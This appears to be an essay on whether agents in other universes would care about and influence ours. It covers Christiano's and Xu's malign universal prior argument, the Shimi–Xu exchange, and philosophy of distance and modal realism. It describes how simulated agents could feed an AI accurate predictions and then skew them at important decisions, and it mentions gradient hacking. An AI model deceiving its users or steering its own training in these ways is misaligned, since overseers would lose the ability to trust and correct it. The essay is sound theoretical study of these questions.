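# Whether agents in other universes have reason to care about ours and to influence it

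## The question and the argument behind it

Some writers on decision theory and ethics hold that agents in other universes could have reason to influence decisions made in ours, even though nothing can pass between their universes and ours. In the usual proposal, they would simulate all or part of our world, and a decision-maker here who took that possibility seriously would choose differently because of it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the idea in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* Mark Xu restated and extended it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an October 2020 essay on the forum LessWrong.

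Christiano and Xu both write mainly about how a civilisation might work out what to simulate, how much it could influence other people's predictions, and what might stop it. They say little about why it would try. Xu suggests that such agents might want access to more resources in other universes, but neither writer explains why they would want them or offers another motive.

### Shimi's question and Xu's answer

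Adam Shimi, also an alignment researcher, commented under Xu's essay that he was still confused about a fairly basic point, which was why these agents would care about our universe at all. His own preferences, he wrote, did not extend to other universes. He suggested one possible explanation that did not require altruism. If people in our universe were running the agents' universe on a computer, the agents might be trying to affect their own world by influencing ours.

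Xu answered that he certainly cared about other universes, and asked whether Shimi, given the chance, would not want to fill one with people living happy and fulfilling lives.

Shimi then conceded that he had no reason to care more about people in his own universe than about people in another. He connected this with the idea of an expanding moral circle, in which concern spreads from kin to nation to species and perhaps beyond. But he thought this settled only whether one *should* care. He rejected the comparison with helping people in a distant poor country because the means are so different. Someone who buys malaria nets knows roughly what the nets will do, while someone who tries to alter another universe through a probability distribution acts very indirectly on a place they know almost nothing about. He concluded that even an altruist would probably not make other universes a high priority.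 The best motive he could find was still the self-interested one, which he likened to gradient hacking, where an AI system in training behaves in ways that steer the changes training makes to it.

In his last reply, Xu said he saw no fundamental difference between direct and indirect influence except in their expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. Other universes were not high on his own list of priorities either, given how little influence he could expect to have, but they were on it. He expected the same of agents elsewhere, and he expected those who control most of their universe to get round to influencing others eventually, because they would get round to most things on their lists.

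Shimi and Xu end up agreeing that other universes would not be a high priority. Their remaining disagreement is over Xu's inference that the beings would eventually act even on a low priority, which depends on an assumption about what they want. A civilisation with a finite set of wants and most of a universe at its disposal will reach the bottom of its list. But if its first want can absorb any quantity of matter and energy, such as a wish for as many happy lives as possible in its own universe, it will get to the lower items only if the next unit of effort does more good in another universe than in its own.

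Shimi's complaint also has two parts, indirectness and ignorance, and Xu's reply answers the first better than the second. Indirectness alone does not reduce expected value, since a long chain of reliable steps is still reliable. Ignorance is more damaging, because an agent who cannot tell whether an action will help or hurt the people it is meant for has an expected gain close to zero, however large the stakes or deep its concern. Expected value calculations should account for ignorance, but this does not settle how large the expected value is.

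### What "another universe" can mean

The phrase "other universes" covers several different things. The least exotic is a region of our own universe beyond the cosmic horizon. Space is expanding, so light that leaves a sufficiently distant galaxy today will never reach us. Such a region presumably has the same physical laws as ours and grew out of the same early conditions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *AI creation and the cosmic host*, observes that the universe need not be infinite for this to matter, because a very large one would probably contain many advanced civilisations. He also notes that some theories of cosmic inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion in the early universe, predict a vast or infinite number of other universes. String theory, he adds, seems to allow a vast number of possible vacuum states, roughly different ways for empty space to be, and each might correspond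 to a separate universe.

Quantum branches are another candidate. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, the universe's wave function contains an enormous number of branches in which events went differently. Two branches share a history until they split, and after that neither affects the other in any way an inhabitant could detect or use.

The philosopher David Lewis defended a more radical version in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986). He argued that every way a world could have been is a way that some world is, and that these possible worlds are as concrete as ours. His concept of a world rules out any spatial, temporal or causal relation between worlds.

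Christiano and Xu mostly have in mind the set of all computable universes, meaning every universe whose whole history a computer program could generate. A simple example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, a grid of cells in which each cell lives or dies at every step according to how many of its neighbours are alive. Its rules fit in a few lines, yet its patterns can grow complex enough to act as working computers. One may hold that all such universes really exist, or only that a program for each of them exists in the way that numbers do. The choice matters to anyone who wants to help the inhabitants, since on the second view there may be nobody to help. Galaxies beyond the horizon have roughly our physics and our limits on computing power, but some computable universes have room for far more computation, and their inhabitants might need only a small share of it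 to simulate a world like ours.

All of these are *causally isolated* from us, meaning that no signal or physical effect can pass between the two universes in either direction. That rules out most of what people normally mean by helping, harming or bargaining. An agent elsewhere cannot send anything here, punish anyone here, check whether a promise was kept, or find out whether its efforts succeeded. Isolation does not rule out knowledge, though. A mathematician can learn facts about a number without receiving a signal from it, and an agent with enough computing power could similarly learn what happens in a universe whose laws and starting conditions it can write down. A simulator, an agent that computes a copy of another universe inside its own, can interfere with the copy but not with the original. The central difficulty in the proposal is explaining how interfering with a copy could make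 any difference to the original.

The agents are called "consequentialists" in this literature, which is likely to mislead readers who know the word from moral philosophy. Christiano says explicitly that he means an agent with preferences, not a believer in the moral theory. A consequentialist in this sense is anything that has preferences about outcomes and plans to bring about the outcomes it prefers. This includes a saint as well as a colony of machines that wants its universe full of copper. The definition doesn't specify whether the preferences concern other universes, so Shimi's question was fair.

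### The universal prior

The argument grew out of a particular way of assigning probabilities. Suppose someone wants to say how likely a string of 0s and 1s is before knowing anything about its source. Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s that they should consider every program that could have produced the string, and count short programs for more than long ones. In symbols, the probability of a string x is

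P(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits. The programs are written in a code in which no complete program is the beginning of another, and this keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. There is a simple way to picture the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)): it is the chance of typing out exactly the program p by flipping a fair coin for each bit. The result is the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. The length of the shortest program that specifies something is its description length, and every extra bit of it halves the weight.

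Xu uses the string 0101 to show how the prior yields predictions. The ratio of the probability of 01010 to that of 01011 gives the odds that the next bit is a 0. Suppose, using invented lengths, that only three programs matter. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 repeatedly. The other two are each 13 bits long and print 0101, then continue with a 1, in different ways. The 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and each of the others has a weight of 1/8,192, a ratio of 8 to 1 to 1. The next bit is therefore a 0 with probability 8/10. If it is a 1 instead, the 10-bit program drops out of the sum and the other two share all the weight.

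If we add a fourth program, only 9 bits long, that also prints 0101 and then a 1, it has a weight of 16 in the same units. The probability of a 1 rises from 2/10 to 18/26, or about 69 per cent. The prior weights programs by length alone, so it makes no difference how the fourth program arrives at its output or how long it takes. It might run for a trillion years first. It might compute an entire universe in which living things evolve, study the laws of their world, and arrange for some part of it to spell out 0101 and then a 1 because they want someone to expect a 1.

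Two further properties of the prior recur in the debate. First, it depends on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. For any two languages, the difference in shortest program length never exceeds a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large. Xu notes that the Game of Life takes 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes depending on the language. The shortest and longest of these differ by 720 bits, so if those two languages defined two versions of the prior, one would give the same universe 2^720 times as much weight as the other. Second, the prior is uncomputable, because evaluating the sum exactly would require knowing whether each program will ever print the data, and no general method can decide that.

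People are interested in such an impractical object because it is, in one respect, an excellent predictor. Marcus Hutter proved in 2001 that anyone who uses it to predict a computable, deterministic sequence makes at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's description length in mistakes. Theorists therefore use it as a model of ideal learning from experience, much as physicists use a frictionless plane in mechanics.

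In a 2016 post, Christiano set out the malign prior argument, which concerns what such an ideal learner would believe. He imagines that people connect a camera to an AI, condition the universal prior on the bits that come out of the camera, and use the predictions to make economically important decisions. A program that produces those bits in the natural way has to specify the laws of physics and then pick out this one sensor from everything else in the universe, which takes many bits. Christiano thought that a different kind of program might be shorter. It would specify some simple universe, run it until life appears and spreads, and then apply a rule, called the output channel, that reads the program's output from a place the inhabitants can control. Inhabitants who understood their own physics could work out that their behaviour contributes to the prior. They could predict the camera accurately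 until an important decision came up, and then skew the prediction in their own favour.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes a long passage in which Christiano describes the inhabitants as looking "across the universes we care about" for spots where someone is using the prior to make important decisions. The phrase presupposes that the inhabitants care about some universes and that ours might be one of them. The paper's main objection, that nobody inside a computable universe can use an uncomputable prior or simulate anyone else using it, does not address this question of motive.

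The debate has continued since, and *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on LessWrong, lists contributions from 2018 to 2025. In one of the most recent, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (April 2025), Cole Wyeth explained that he had partly come to accept the argument after long doubting it. His earlier view is a natural one. If the prior is a sound guide to what to believe, and it gives serious weight to the idea that its user is inside a simulation whose owners mean to interfere, then the user should take that idea seriously too. On this view, the user has learned something about their situation, and it is a mistake to call this an attack.

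### The argument in five premises

The case for influence from other universes does not depend on the universal prior in every detail. A decision-maker who had never heard of Solomonoff could still wonder whether somebody was simulating them in order to sway them. Stated generally, the argument needs five premises:

1. Consequentialist agents exist in universes that are causally isolated from ours.
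2. Some of them value what happens in universes like ours.
3. They can influence decisions made in such universes without any contact.
4. The gain they can expect from doing so exceeds the cost.
5. Neither rival agents with other aims, nor the response of the decision-makers they are trying to influence, cancels the gain.

What follows assumes for the sake of argument that the agents exist, and there is some support for this assumption. Xu estimates that the rules of the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a rule for reading the output would together take about 16 bytes, and he gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. He has no way to check the figure for the starting pattern, as he more or less admits. The estimate also shows at most that short programs for inhabited universes exist. Whether a universe exists because a program for it does is a metaphysical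 question that the length of the program cannot settle. The assumption is much less demanding for agents beyond the cosmic horizon, since it requires only that space is big enough and that life is not too rare.

The argument needs at least one kind of agent that cares about universes like ours, can simulate them, and has enough resources to spare for doing so. The universes with the most computing power may be so unlike ours that their inhabitants find nothing here to value, while the agents most like us, and most inclined to care, may have computers no better than ours. Xu says that the malign prior argument is closer to an existence claim than to a claim about all agents, and that at least one universe probably meets the conditions even if most are too complicated or have uninterested inhabitants. That is plausible given the number of universes, but a single universe that meets every condition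 may carry very little weight.

Three conclusions that one might draw from the premises are also easy to confuse. The weakest is that some agents elsewhere have *a reason* to influence decisions here. They have one if they value something here and could promote it, though the reason may be tiny and easily outweighed. A stronger conclusion is that some of them *would act* on the reason, which requires that they notice it, are able to act, and don't always have a better use for the same resources. The strongest is that influencing universes like ours would be *a priority* for them, to which they would devote a large part of their resources. Shimi's doubts were about priority. Xu claimed that such agents have a reason and predicted that they would act on it, but said that influencing other universes was not a priority for him.

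A person who asks what we owe to other universes may need only the conclusion that agents have a reason to act. Christiano's argument also requires that some of them do act, though surprisingly few need to. He argues that if a civilisation has a plausible motive to do something, we should give at least a small probability to its doing so, and that a small probability lowers its weight in the universal prior relatively little. If only one civilisation in a thousand tries to influence others, the effect on the weight is about the same as adding ten bits of description length, since 2^10 is 1,024. Ten bits is little beside the length of a program that has to locate one camera in a whole universe. But these reductions compound, so if success depends on ten separate things, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance given the ones before, the penalty is about a hundred bits, and it does not apply to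 programs that contain no agents.

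## Whether isolation is a reason to care less

Shimi thought that trying to help people in another universe was too unlike sending malaria nets to a distant country for the comparison to settle much. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether distance itself weakens a duty to help, or does so only because of other things that tend to come with it. We can ask the same about causal isolation.

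### Singer and Kamm on distance

Peter Singer began the modern debate in 1972 with *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*. In his example, someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. Wading in will muddy the walker's clothes, but nobody thinks that is a good enough reason to let the child die. Singer explained this judgement with a general principle: if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so. A weaker version requires us to act only when we would give up nothing morally significant. Neither version includes distance, and Singer wrote that it makes no moral difference whether he can help a neighbour's child ten yards away or a Bengali ten thousand miles away whose name he will never know.

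Singer (2004) explained in *Outsiders* that distance can matter in practice, because it can affect how certain we are that our help will reach the right person and do them good, and that can change what we ought to do. He denied only that distance matters once we have allowed for such effects. He added that, as far as he knew, nobody disputed this.

Frances Kamm does dispute it. In *The new problem of distance in morality*, Kamm (2004) says the usual question is whether we have a stronger duty to aid strangers just because they are physically near us, other things being equal. She compares cases that differ, as far as possible, only in distance. In one pair, a traveller abroad is the only person who knows that some children are drowning, and can save one of them by putting $500 into a machine that operates rescue equipment. The pond is beside the traveller in one version and in a distant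 part of the country in the other. Kamm judges that the duty is stronger when the pond is near. The traveller knows the same facts, pays the same amount and can be equally sure of success in both versions, so anyone who agrees with her can't attribute the difference to cost or uncertainty.

According to the University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations*, Kamm's rationale is that a nearby emergency "looms larger" to a human being than a remote one. She thinks we may let this point of view guide our actions, and that doing so gives us strong duties to the people near us.

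Her conclusion is awkward when the nearest helper is not the most capable one. The philosopher Anna Hartford points out that if nearness counts in itself, the nearest countries have the greatest obligation to refugees, whether or not they have the money and infrastructure to cope. She also connects the idea with the dangerous journeys refugees make to get close enough to have a stronger claim.

Scott Alexander gives a different kind of counterexample in his essay *More Drowning Children*. A surgeon is operating on a patient in China through a telepresence robot when a medical student in the operating room starts choking. If the surgeon can save the student with the robot, being thousands of miles away seems to be no excuse for not doing so. A defender of Kamm could reply that the surgeon counts as near because the robot's hands are in the room. But then being near someone means being able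 to act where they are, however many miles away they are.

Even if Kamm is right that we have stronger duties to people nearby and may put them first, it does not follow that a distant person's suffering is less bad, or that someone who chooses to relieve it is making a mistake. Her rationale also depends on a human viewpoint, from which some things are close and others far away, and it is hard to know what would seem close to a civilisation that spans a galaxy and can simulate other universes in whatever detail it likes. Some pairs of universes have no spatial relation, so they are neither near nor far apart. A principle about distance does not apply to them unless we extend it to isolation, and that extension needs its own argument.

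### What comes with distance

Distance usually makes helping harder in several ways, and isolation makes some of these difficulties impossible to overcome. Most of them affect only what a helper can achieve, but on certain moral theories, one or two also affect how much the helper should care.

Lack of information is the most familiar reason to care less about distant people. A donor usually knows less about a village abroad than about the next street, so a gift to the village is less likely to do any good. This ignorance makes it harder to help, but it doesn't make the villagers' hunger any less bad. Isolation does not necessarily increase ignorance. A simulator might have a complete record of what a person in its simulation thinks and feels, which is more than any aid agency has. But isolation does completely remove feedback. An agency can count malaria cases before and after it hands out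 nets, and change its methods if the number does not fall. An agent in another universe can rerun its simulation, but that only checks its calculations. If it is wrong about the physical laws or starting conditions of the universe it wants to help, it will never receive evidence from that universe to correct the mistake.

Isolation also rules out every ordinary means of helping. Singer's principle applies only to what is in our power, so it imposes no duty on an agent that can do nothing for another universe. The agent may still care. We can do nothing for the people who died in the Black Death, but it would be odd to conclude from this that what happened to them was not very bad. Without a means of helping, concern doesn't change what anyone does, but it can if someone discovers one. The case for influence from other universes depends on there being such a means.

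To separate isolation from the lack of means to help, suppose that a ship carries a thousand strangers so far away that the expansion of space eventually puts them and us beyond the reach of each other's signals. Nobody on board notices when this happens. If isolation in itself made people's lives less important, an injury to a passenger would matter less the day after that moment than the day before. Now suppose that, before the ship leaves, an engineer finds a fault that will kill everyone on board, but only long after they have passed out of reach. She plainly has a reason to repair it, and whether they will be within reach when they die seems irrelevant to that reason.

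The example suggests that losing contact with people does not make their deaths unimportant. It does not show that anyone could help a universe that was never in contact with their own, because the engineer can affect the passengers in the ordinary way before they leave.

Reciprocity is a harder case because some philosophers do tie morality to it. David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), derived moral constraints from what self-interested people would agree to for their mutual benefit. Someone who can neither help nor harm us has nothing to offer. On a theory like this, isolation would be a conclusive reason to give people less consideration, since isolated universes can exchange nothing by ordinary means. But the theory also excludes many beings in our own world, because people who will live in five hundred years cannot repay us, and neither can most animals. Anyone who thinks we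 owe them something already believes that morality doesn't require reciprocity. Under a proposal called acausal trade, isolated agents could also exchange favours by predicting each other. If this works, isolation would not exclude them even on Gauthier's terms.

Shared institutions mainly affect which kind of duty people have. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) that duties of economic justice hold only among people who live under a common state, but that we have a more basic humanitarian duty to relieve extreme need anywhere. Two isolated universes have no common state, law or market and never will, so if Nagel is right, their inhabitants do not owe each other fair economic shares. A wish to relieve suffering in another universe would be humanitarian, so his argument does not rule it out.

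Finally, somebody else is often better placed to help. A lifeguard on the beach should go in after a drowning swimmer before a stranger a mile away does, because the lifeguard will do it better, but that doesn't make the swimmer's life worth any less. The difference is extreme for isolated universes, since any inhabitant can do things there that no outsider can. Outsiders can therefore reasonably leave ordinary problems to the inhabitants, unless the inhabitants cannot solve them or are causing them.

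### If every possible world exists

A more radical reason for leaving good deeds to others is that somebody, somewhere, will do them whatever we decide. This argument comes from the debate over modal realism, David Lewis's view that all possible worlds are as concrete as ours. On this view, Phillip Bricker (2014) explains, merely possible worlds differ from ours only in their relation to us. The word "actual" works like "here". We call our world actual because we are in it, and the inhabitants of other worlds can call theirs actual for the same reason.

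Robert Adams found this hard to accept. In *Theories of Actuality*, Adams (1974) wrote that we do not believe Henry Kissinger differs from the Wizard of Oz only in how each is related to us. We also do not think it bad that evils occur in a merely possible world, though it would be bad if they were actual. If Lewis were right, an evil that we prevented here would occur in some other world anyway. Adams asked what would then be wrong with bringing it about here, and doubted that Lewis's theory could give a completely satisfying answer.

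Adams was arguing against Lewis, not recommending indifference. But someone who believes in all the other worlds could take his argument as a reason to stop trying. Kristie Miller describes the threat as one of moral indifference, because nothing we do could change the overall amount of good. Suppose two worlds are exactly alike until a passer-by reaches a pond where a child is drowning. The passer-by saves the child in one world and walks on in the other. If every possible world exists, both of these do, and together they contain one rescue and one drowning, whichever passer-by you are.

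This differs from the more familiar worry about determinism. In a deterministic universe the past and the laws of nature settle whether the child will live, but the child's survival still depends on the passer-by's choice. If the passer-by had chosen differently, the total amount of good would have been different, whereas in Lewis's system it would have been the same.

The argument applies to an agent deciding whether to help another universe. Some possible world contains an agent just like this one that helps, and another contains one that doesn't. The same holds if we replace Lewis's possible worlds with computable universes, provided that all of them exist, that they include every such alternative, and that each counts equally. If some count for more than others, the total could depend on where the good things happen.

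Mark Heller pressed the objection in 2003 with a story about drowning children, which Cresswell quotes at length in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can* (2005). Righty is drowning on Earth, and only Roz can save her. Lefty is drowning on the distant planet Faarov, and only Lisa can save Lefty. Roz and Lisa are in identical mental states. If Roz chooses to save Righty, the first physical sign of her choice will be an electron in her brain going into a spin-up state. If she chooses not to, the electron will go into a spin-down state. The same is true of Lisa and Lefty. But the laws of nature ensure that the two electrons always have opposite spins, so exactly one of the children will live.

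Heller thinks Roz may have no clear obligation to save Righty in these circumstances. He also thinks that if modal realism were true, we would all be in Roz's position all the time. Since it is obviously wrong to walk past a drowning child, he concludes that modal realism is false.

The case depends on the link between the electrons, not on the distance between the children. Faarov is in the same universe as Earth, and if Lisa's choice were independent of Roz's, we would all expect Roz to save Righty. So Heller's reasoning excuses an agent from helping another universe only if some other agent will do the opposite of whatever it does. A matching agent who does the opposite is guaranteed to exist if the collection of universes contains every possible history, but not if the collection is merely large, like one that cosmic inflation might produce. Similar agents in the same situation will tend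 to choose alike, so one agent's decision to help is some evidence that others have decided to help too.

Philosophers also disagree about whether Roz should let the link affect her decision. *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem* (Hill 2022) compares her situation to a puzzle about two boxes, one closed and the other holding a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and has left it empty if it expected you to take both. Lewis thought you should take both, because the million is already there or it isn't, and the second box gains you a thousand either way. If we reason about rescues the same way, we hold fixed what our counterparts in other worlds do, and saving the child in front of us always means one more child saved. Hill concludes that if Lewis was right about the boxes, our acts do make a difference and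 we should prevent the evil, even if modal realism is true.

An agent in another universe who reasons as Lewis did still has reason to save a child drowning in a nearby pond, but will see no way to help us. The decision theory behind this reasoning counts only what an act causes, and an act in one universe causes nothing in another that is isolated from it.

### Lewis's own world

Lewis answered Adams in section 2.6 of *On the Plurality of Worlds*, "A Road to Indifference?". He agreed that nobody can change what the whole system of worlds is like, and thought it futile to want to. But he denied that our ordinary aims are about the whole system, and wrote of evils in other worlds that they "aren't your evils." On his account, I want to be a certain way myself. Cresswell illustrates this with a lottery, where a person who wants to win knows that somebody will win whatever happens, and still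 wants to be the one. Likewise, someone who wants not to be cruel has what they want if they are not cruel, even though a counterpart in another world is.

Lewis called our moral aims "egocentric", but Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, warns against taking this to mean selfish. Concern for one's family, one's country or the whole planet is egocentric in Lewis's sense. Lewis limited moral concern to the world we live in. "An ethics of our own world is quite universalistic enough", he wrote, and he suspected that it was already too universalistic, because it betrayed our particular affections. He thought modal realism was a problem only for very pure utilitarians, who want to maximise the total good wherever it occurs and whoever enjoys it.

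Lewis's position supports indifference to other universes more directly than any of the others. His case does not depend on agents knowing little about other universes or having little power to affect them, so better computers would not weaken it. An agent in another universe that shared his outlook could know everything about our lives, be able to improve them, and still think they were not its concern.

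How much weight this deserves depends on whether one accepts partiality. Cresswell finds it a strange thing to say about morality, and compares it to the remark, common in discussions of world poverty, that we are responsible for our own. He observes that this is a substantive moral opinion and that some people reject it. Singer is one of them. Lewis seems to have applied much the same opinion on Earth. According to Nolan, he thought it permissible to do less than we can for people who are suitably "separated" from us, and did not accept that we must make great sacrifices for distant strangers. In limiting moral concern to our own world, he was therefore extending a view about loyalty that he held anyway. Somebody who thinks that a Bengali's life matters as much as a neighbour's can accept everything Lewis said about the structure of possible worlds and still reject that limit.

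By Lewis's definition, causal isolation isn't enough to put someone outside our world. He counted anything with a spatial relation to us as part of it, so it includes galaxies beyond the cosmic horizon, and an ethics of our own world covers their inhabitants.

Lewis also allowed for exceptions. He rejected consequentialism as an everyday ethics but accepted it as a limiting case. Nolan takes this to mean that the lives of thousands or millions of innocent people can matter more than duty and honour. Nolan also suspects that Lewis was objecting to moral systems concerned only with everyone's welfare, not to giving everyone's welfare some weight. An agent with such views would start out much more interested in its own world, but it might still think it should prevent an enormous disaster in ours if doing so required little sacrifice.

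### Whether ordinary altruism survives

Cresswell thinks that Lewis did not need to appeal to whose evils they are. Modal realism is partly a theory about what "possible" means, and in that theory, "my counterpart saves the child in another world" just means that I could have saved the child. That is what makes me blameworthy for walking past, because if no counterpart of mine saved the child, I could not have done so either. For the sake of argument, Cresswell adopts a simple test of obligation: an agent should do something if some world open to them in which they do it is better than every open world in which they don't. We can apply this test to Roz and Righty without deciding what possible worlds are.

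His defence works for possible worlds but not for disconnected parts of the actual one. Cresswell says that if actuality contained separate regions in which every possibility came true, that would be a further fact about how things are, with the moral consequences that Adams and Heller feared. Most of the universes that concern us here are disconnected parts of the actual world. If inflation has produced others, they actually exist, and their inhabitants are not just ways we might have been.

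Whether the total is fixed in such universes depends on what they contain. If there are finitely many people and nothing ensures that each rescue is matched by a death elsewhere, saving one more person raises the total by one life, whether there are ten universes or a trillion. Infinite numbers cause the problem. Nick Bostrom argues in *Infinite Ethics* that in certain infinite worlds, human action cannot change the sum of happiness, or even its average.

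If our inability to change an infinite total is a reason to ignore other universes, it is equally a reason to ignore a child drowning in front of us, since saving that child would not change the total either. Anyone who thinks we should save the child therefore needs a way of valuing acts that does not depend on changing the total. The obvious candidate is to count the difference an act makes. This would include differences made in other universes, so it gives no reason to ignore them if there is any way of affecting them.

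An agent also cannot escape the problem by following Heller and treating the absurd conclusion as evidence that the other universes do not exist. Barber (2019), in *Is Metaphysics Immune to Moral Refutation?*, notes that when a new scientific theory conflicts with our moral assumptions, we may check the data more carefully, but we don't count the conflict as evidence against the theory. He asks whether the same is true of philosophical theories. Whatever the answer is for modal realism, an infinite cosmos is a hypothesis in physics, so we cannot refute it by pointing out that it would make ethics difficult.

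Isolation alone therefore does not remove a reason to care. An agent who already cares impartially about distant strangers in its own universe would need a further principle to exclude us, such as Lewis's loyalty to one's own world or Gauthier's requirement of mutual benefit. Some agents will hold such a principle. Others will not care about strangers anywhere, and that would not make them irrational.

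The comparison with foreign aid is much less useful for explaining how an agent could help. A donor can reach a distant village through banks, ships and people who hang bed nets, and if one of these fails, somebody can find out and try another. An agent in another universe can only run a computation of our universe, and even if that computation is accurate in every detail, the people in it are not the ones the agent set out to help.

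## What agents in other universes are likely to value

An agent may ignore other universes even if it has no good reason to. Many people agree that a stranger's life matters as much as a friend's, yet never give a stranger anything. Whether some agents value what happens in universes like ours therefore depends partly on their psychology, which nobody has observed. We can still list the motives that might lead an agent to care about a universe it will never have contact with, ask what each motive requires the agent to want or believe, and look for evidence of how common those wants and beliefs are.

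Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) examines whether agents in different universes could cooperate because they reason alike. It gives two conditions that also apply more widely. An agent has to care about the state of the world, not only about its own experiences or conduct, and it has to care about what happens outside its own part of the multiverse. For example, if a monk's only aim is to keep his vows, nothing that happens in another universe could give him more or less of what he wants.

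### Welfare, copies and resources

Xu's answer to Shimi appealed to benevolence. This motive requires an agent to value welfare regardless of who has it, and also to recognise ours, which may be difficult. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argues that human values are fragile, in that a future shaped by all but one of them could be nearly worthless to us. For example, a mind with almost every human value but no sense of boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. Oesterheld considers a more general version, in which resources are worth almost nothing to an evolved being unless its own detailed values guide their use. If that is right, a benevolent civilisation with a slightly different idea of a good life might value our best possible future little more than an empty universe.

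Oesterheld thinks Yudkowsky overstates how fragile value is, since a universe of monotonous happiness would still be far better than one full of suffering. He admits that his own values, which prioritize preventing suffering, may influence this judgment. An agent with the same priority would need to understand less about us, because it would have to know when we are in pain but would not need a full account of what makes a human life go well.

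Agents in other universes may also want more of their own kind to exist. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu imagines agents who influence us to run a program that contains them, and so "write themselves into existence" in our universe. But some agents who care about their own kind would have no reason to do this. Oesterheld invents a species called the Namuhs, who care only about Namuhs and are indifferent even to simulated ones. Their bodies need slightly different laws of physics from ours, so no real Namuh could live here, and they would have no interest in what we do. He also imagines a civilisation of mathematicians who want as much interesting mathematical knowledge as possible. Once one of them knows a proof, a second copy of it anywhere in the multiverse adds nothing. An agent that valued its own kind in the same way would not want copies of itself in our universe or any other.

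A commenter under Xu's essay had a different doubt. Because the programs with the most weight are very short, he thought the agents could at best bring about some kind of life that might have evolved in their universe. That would be like humans spending a billion years to get slime moulds re-created after we are gone. He thought intelligent beings mostly value in themselves what distinguishes them from their neighbours, which a short program cannot specify.

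The objection is mistaken because a short program can produce something complex. A few lines of code can generate a universe whose inhabitants have long histories and elaborate cultures, and if those inhabitants control the output channel, they can write as detailed a description of themselves as they like. The commenter's remark about neighbours is harder to dismiss, because members of a civilisation might all want copies and still disagree bitterly about who should be copied.

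Xu suggested that the agents want resources. This draws on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means, such as energy, materials and influence. The idea is plausible on a single planet, where someone who seizes a neighbour's steel can use it for almost anything. But nobody can take steel out of an isolated universe, so it is useful only to an agent that already values what could be made from it there.

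Oesterheld imagines a queen who rules a whole universe and wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. Our iron is as useful to her as her own if she counts paperclips in every universe, but useless if she counts only those in hers. A wish for resources elsewhere is therefore not an independent motive, and it cannot explain why an agent would care about other universes in the first place. An agent might want control of one universe to influence several more, as Xu suggests, but it must value the contents of at least one universe in the series for their own sake.

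Xu also mentions agents who might simply like making good predictions, even about unimportant decisions. Such agents might want our universe to be more predictable, which could be bad for us. He puts little trust in this idea and warns that speculating about what simulated agents prefer is likely to lead to mistakes.

### Motives that begin at home

Christiano returned to the question in 2021 with a story told from the agents' point of view. He did not think it especially realistic, but hoped it would clear up common confusions. In the story, an old civilisation has spread through its universe and learned a great deal of physics. It discovers that the laws of its universe amount to a tiny Turing machine, perhaps one with 22 states. (A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer used to define what is computable.) The inhabitants have simulated huge numbers of other civilisations, and know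 that perhaps one in a million thinks of computation in terms of Turing machines. They don't regard Turing machines as a natural measure of simplicity, or think that a world is deeply meaningful because a small one can generate it.

So they take the discovery as a clue. Their universe is the kind that would turn up if someone elsewhere were working out a universal prior, and that person might live in a more meaningful world than theirs. They still care a great deal about what happens at home, but they use a tiny fraction of their resources to influence the world outside.

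The inhabitants know that the clue is not decisive, because a universe could have simple laws without being part of anybody's reasoning. They also need a value judgement that physics cannot supply. Someone certain that our universe was part of another person's calculation could still think that the people inside it mattered as much as anyone outside, and carry on as before. When a critic pressed him, Christiano gave a plainer motive, which is again benevolence. He supposed that the agents want something such as human flourishing and see a chance to produce more of it in another universe. In the same discussion he said that his main uncertainty about the wider question was whether any sophisticated civilisation would be motivated to do this kind of thing.

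Shimi's preferred motive is the self-interest of agents whose universe we are computing. This motive requires neither benevolence nor a theory about which worlds are meaningful. Such agents would want the computer to stay on, and they might hope for better treatment. Self-interest of this kind must be very common among evolved beings, but here it requires some unusual beliefs. The agents must think that somebody is computing them, that this person's decisions respond to what they do, and that the response will come in time to benefit them.

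A universe running on somebody's computer is causally connected to the room where the computer stands, because its output reaches people there who can alter the program or switch it off. The most ordinary motive on the list therefore gives agents a reason to influence only people with whom they have a physical connection. It cannot explain why an agent would care about a universe that is not computing that agent and is unlikely ever to do so.

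The commenter who brought up slime moulds doubted that the agents would have much motivation, because nobody outside would look at the output until they were "all dead and gone". Xu replied that consequentialists care about their values after they are dead. Humans certainly do to some extent. *One World versus Many* (2009), a critique of the many-worlds interpretation, observes that people care about how their descendants will fare after their own death, and that some divide their estates equally while others divide them according to need. It adds that people tend to care more about immediate descendants than distant ones, and follow no well-defined formula in doing so. It asks why we should expect evolution or rationality to have equipped us any better to care about our descendants in a multiverse. Wills show that people care about what happens after their death, but they are poor evidence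 that anyone would care about strangers in a universe where they have no descendants.

Bostrom's *AI creation and the cosmic host* describes a more indirect motive. His "cosmic host" is whatever agents have the most influence over the cosmos as a whole, and he suggests that they may care about regions they do not control. They may do so out of benevolence, but he also describes a case in which one member of the host wants a person to act in a certain way because a second member will predict that person's action and change its own behaviour in response. The first member might have no interest in us and want only to influence the second, but the second would still need an independent reason to pay attention to us.

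### What evolved beings probably care about

To estimate the values of agents we cannot observe, Oesterheld proposes studying humans, as a sample of evolved beings, and studying biological and cultural evolution, which presumably shape values elsewhere too. He says that, on conventional views of physics, almost everyone in the multiverse either evolved or descends from something that did. He recommends combining these approaches by starting from attitudes found in humans and asking whether evolution would tend to produce them anywhere. He also warns against inventing plausible stories that make every human attitude seem universal.

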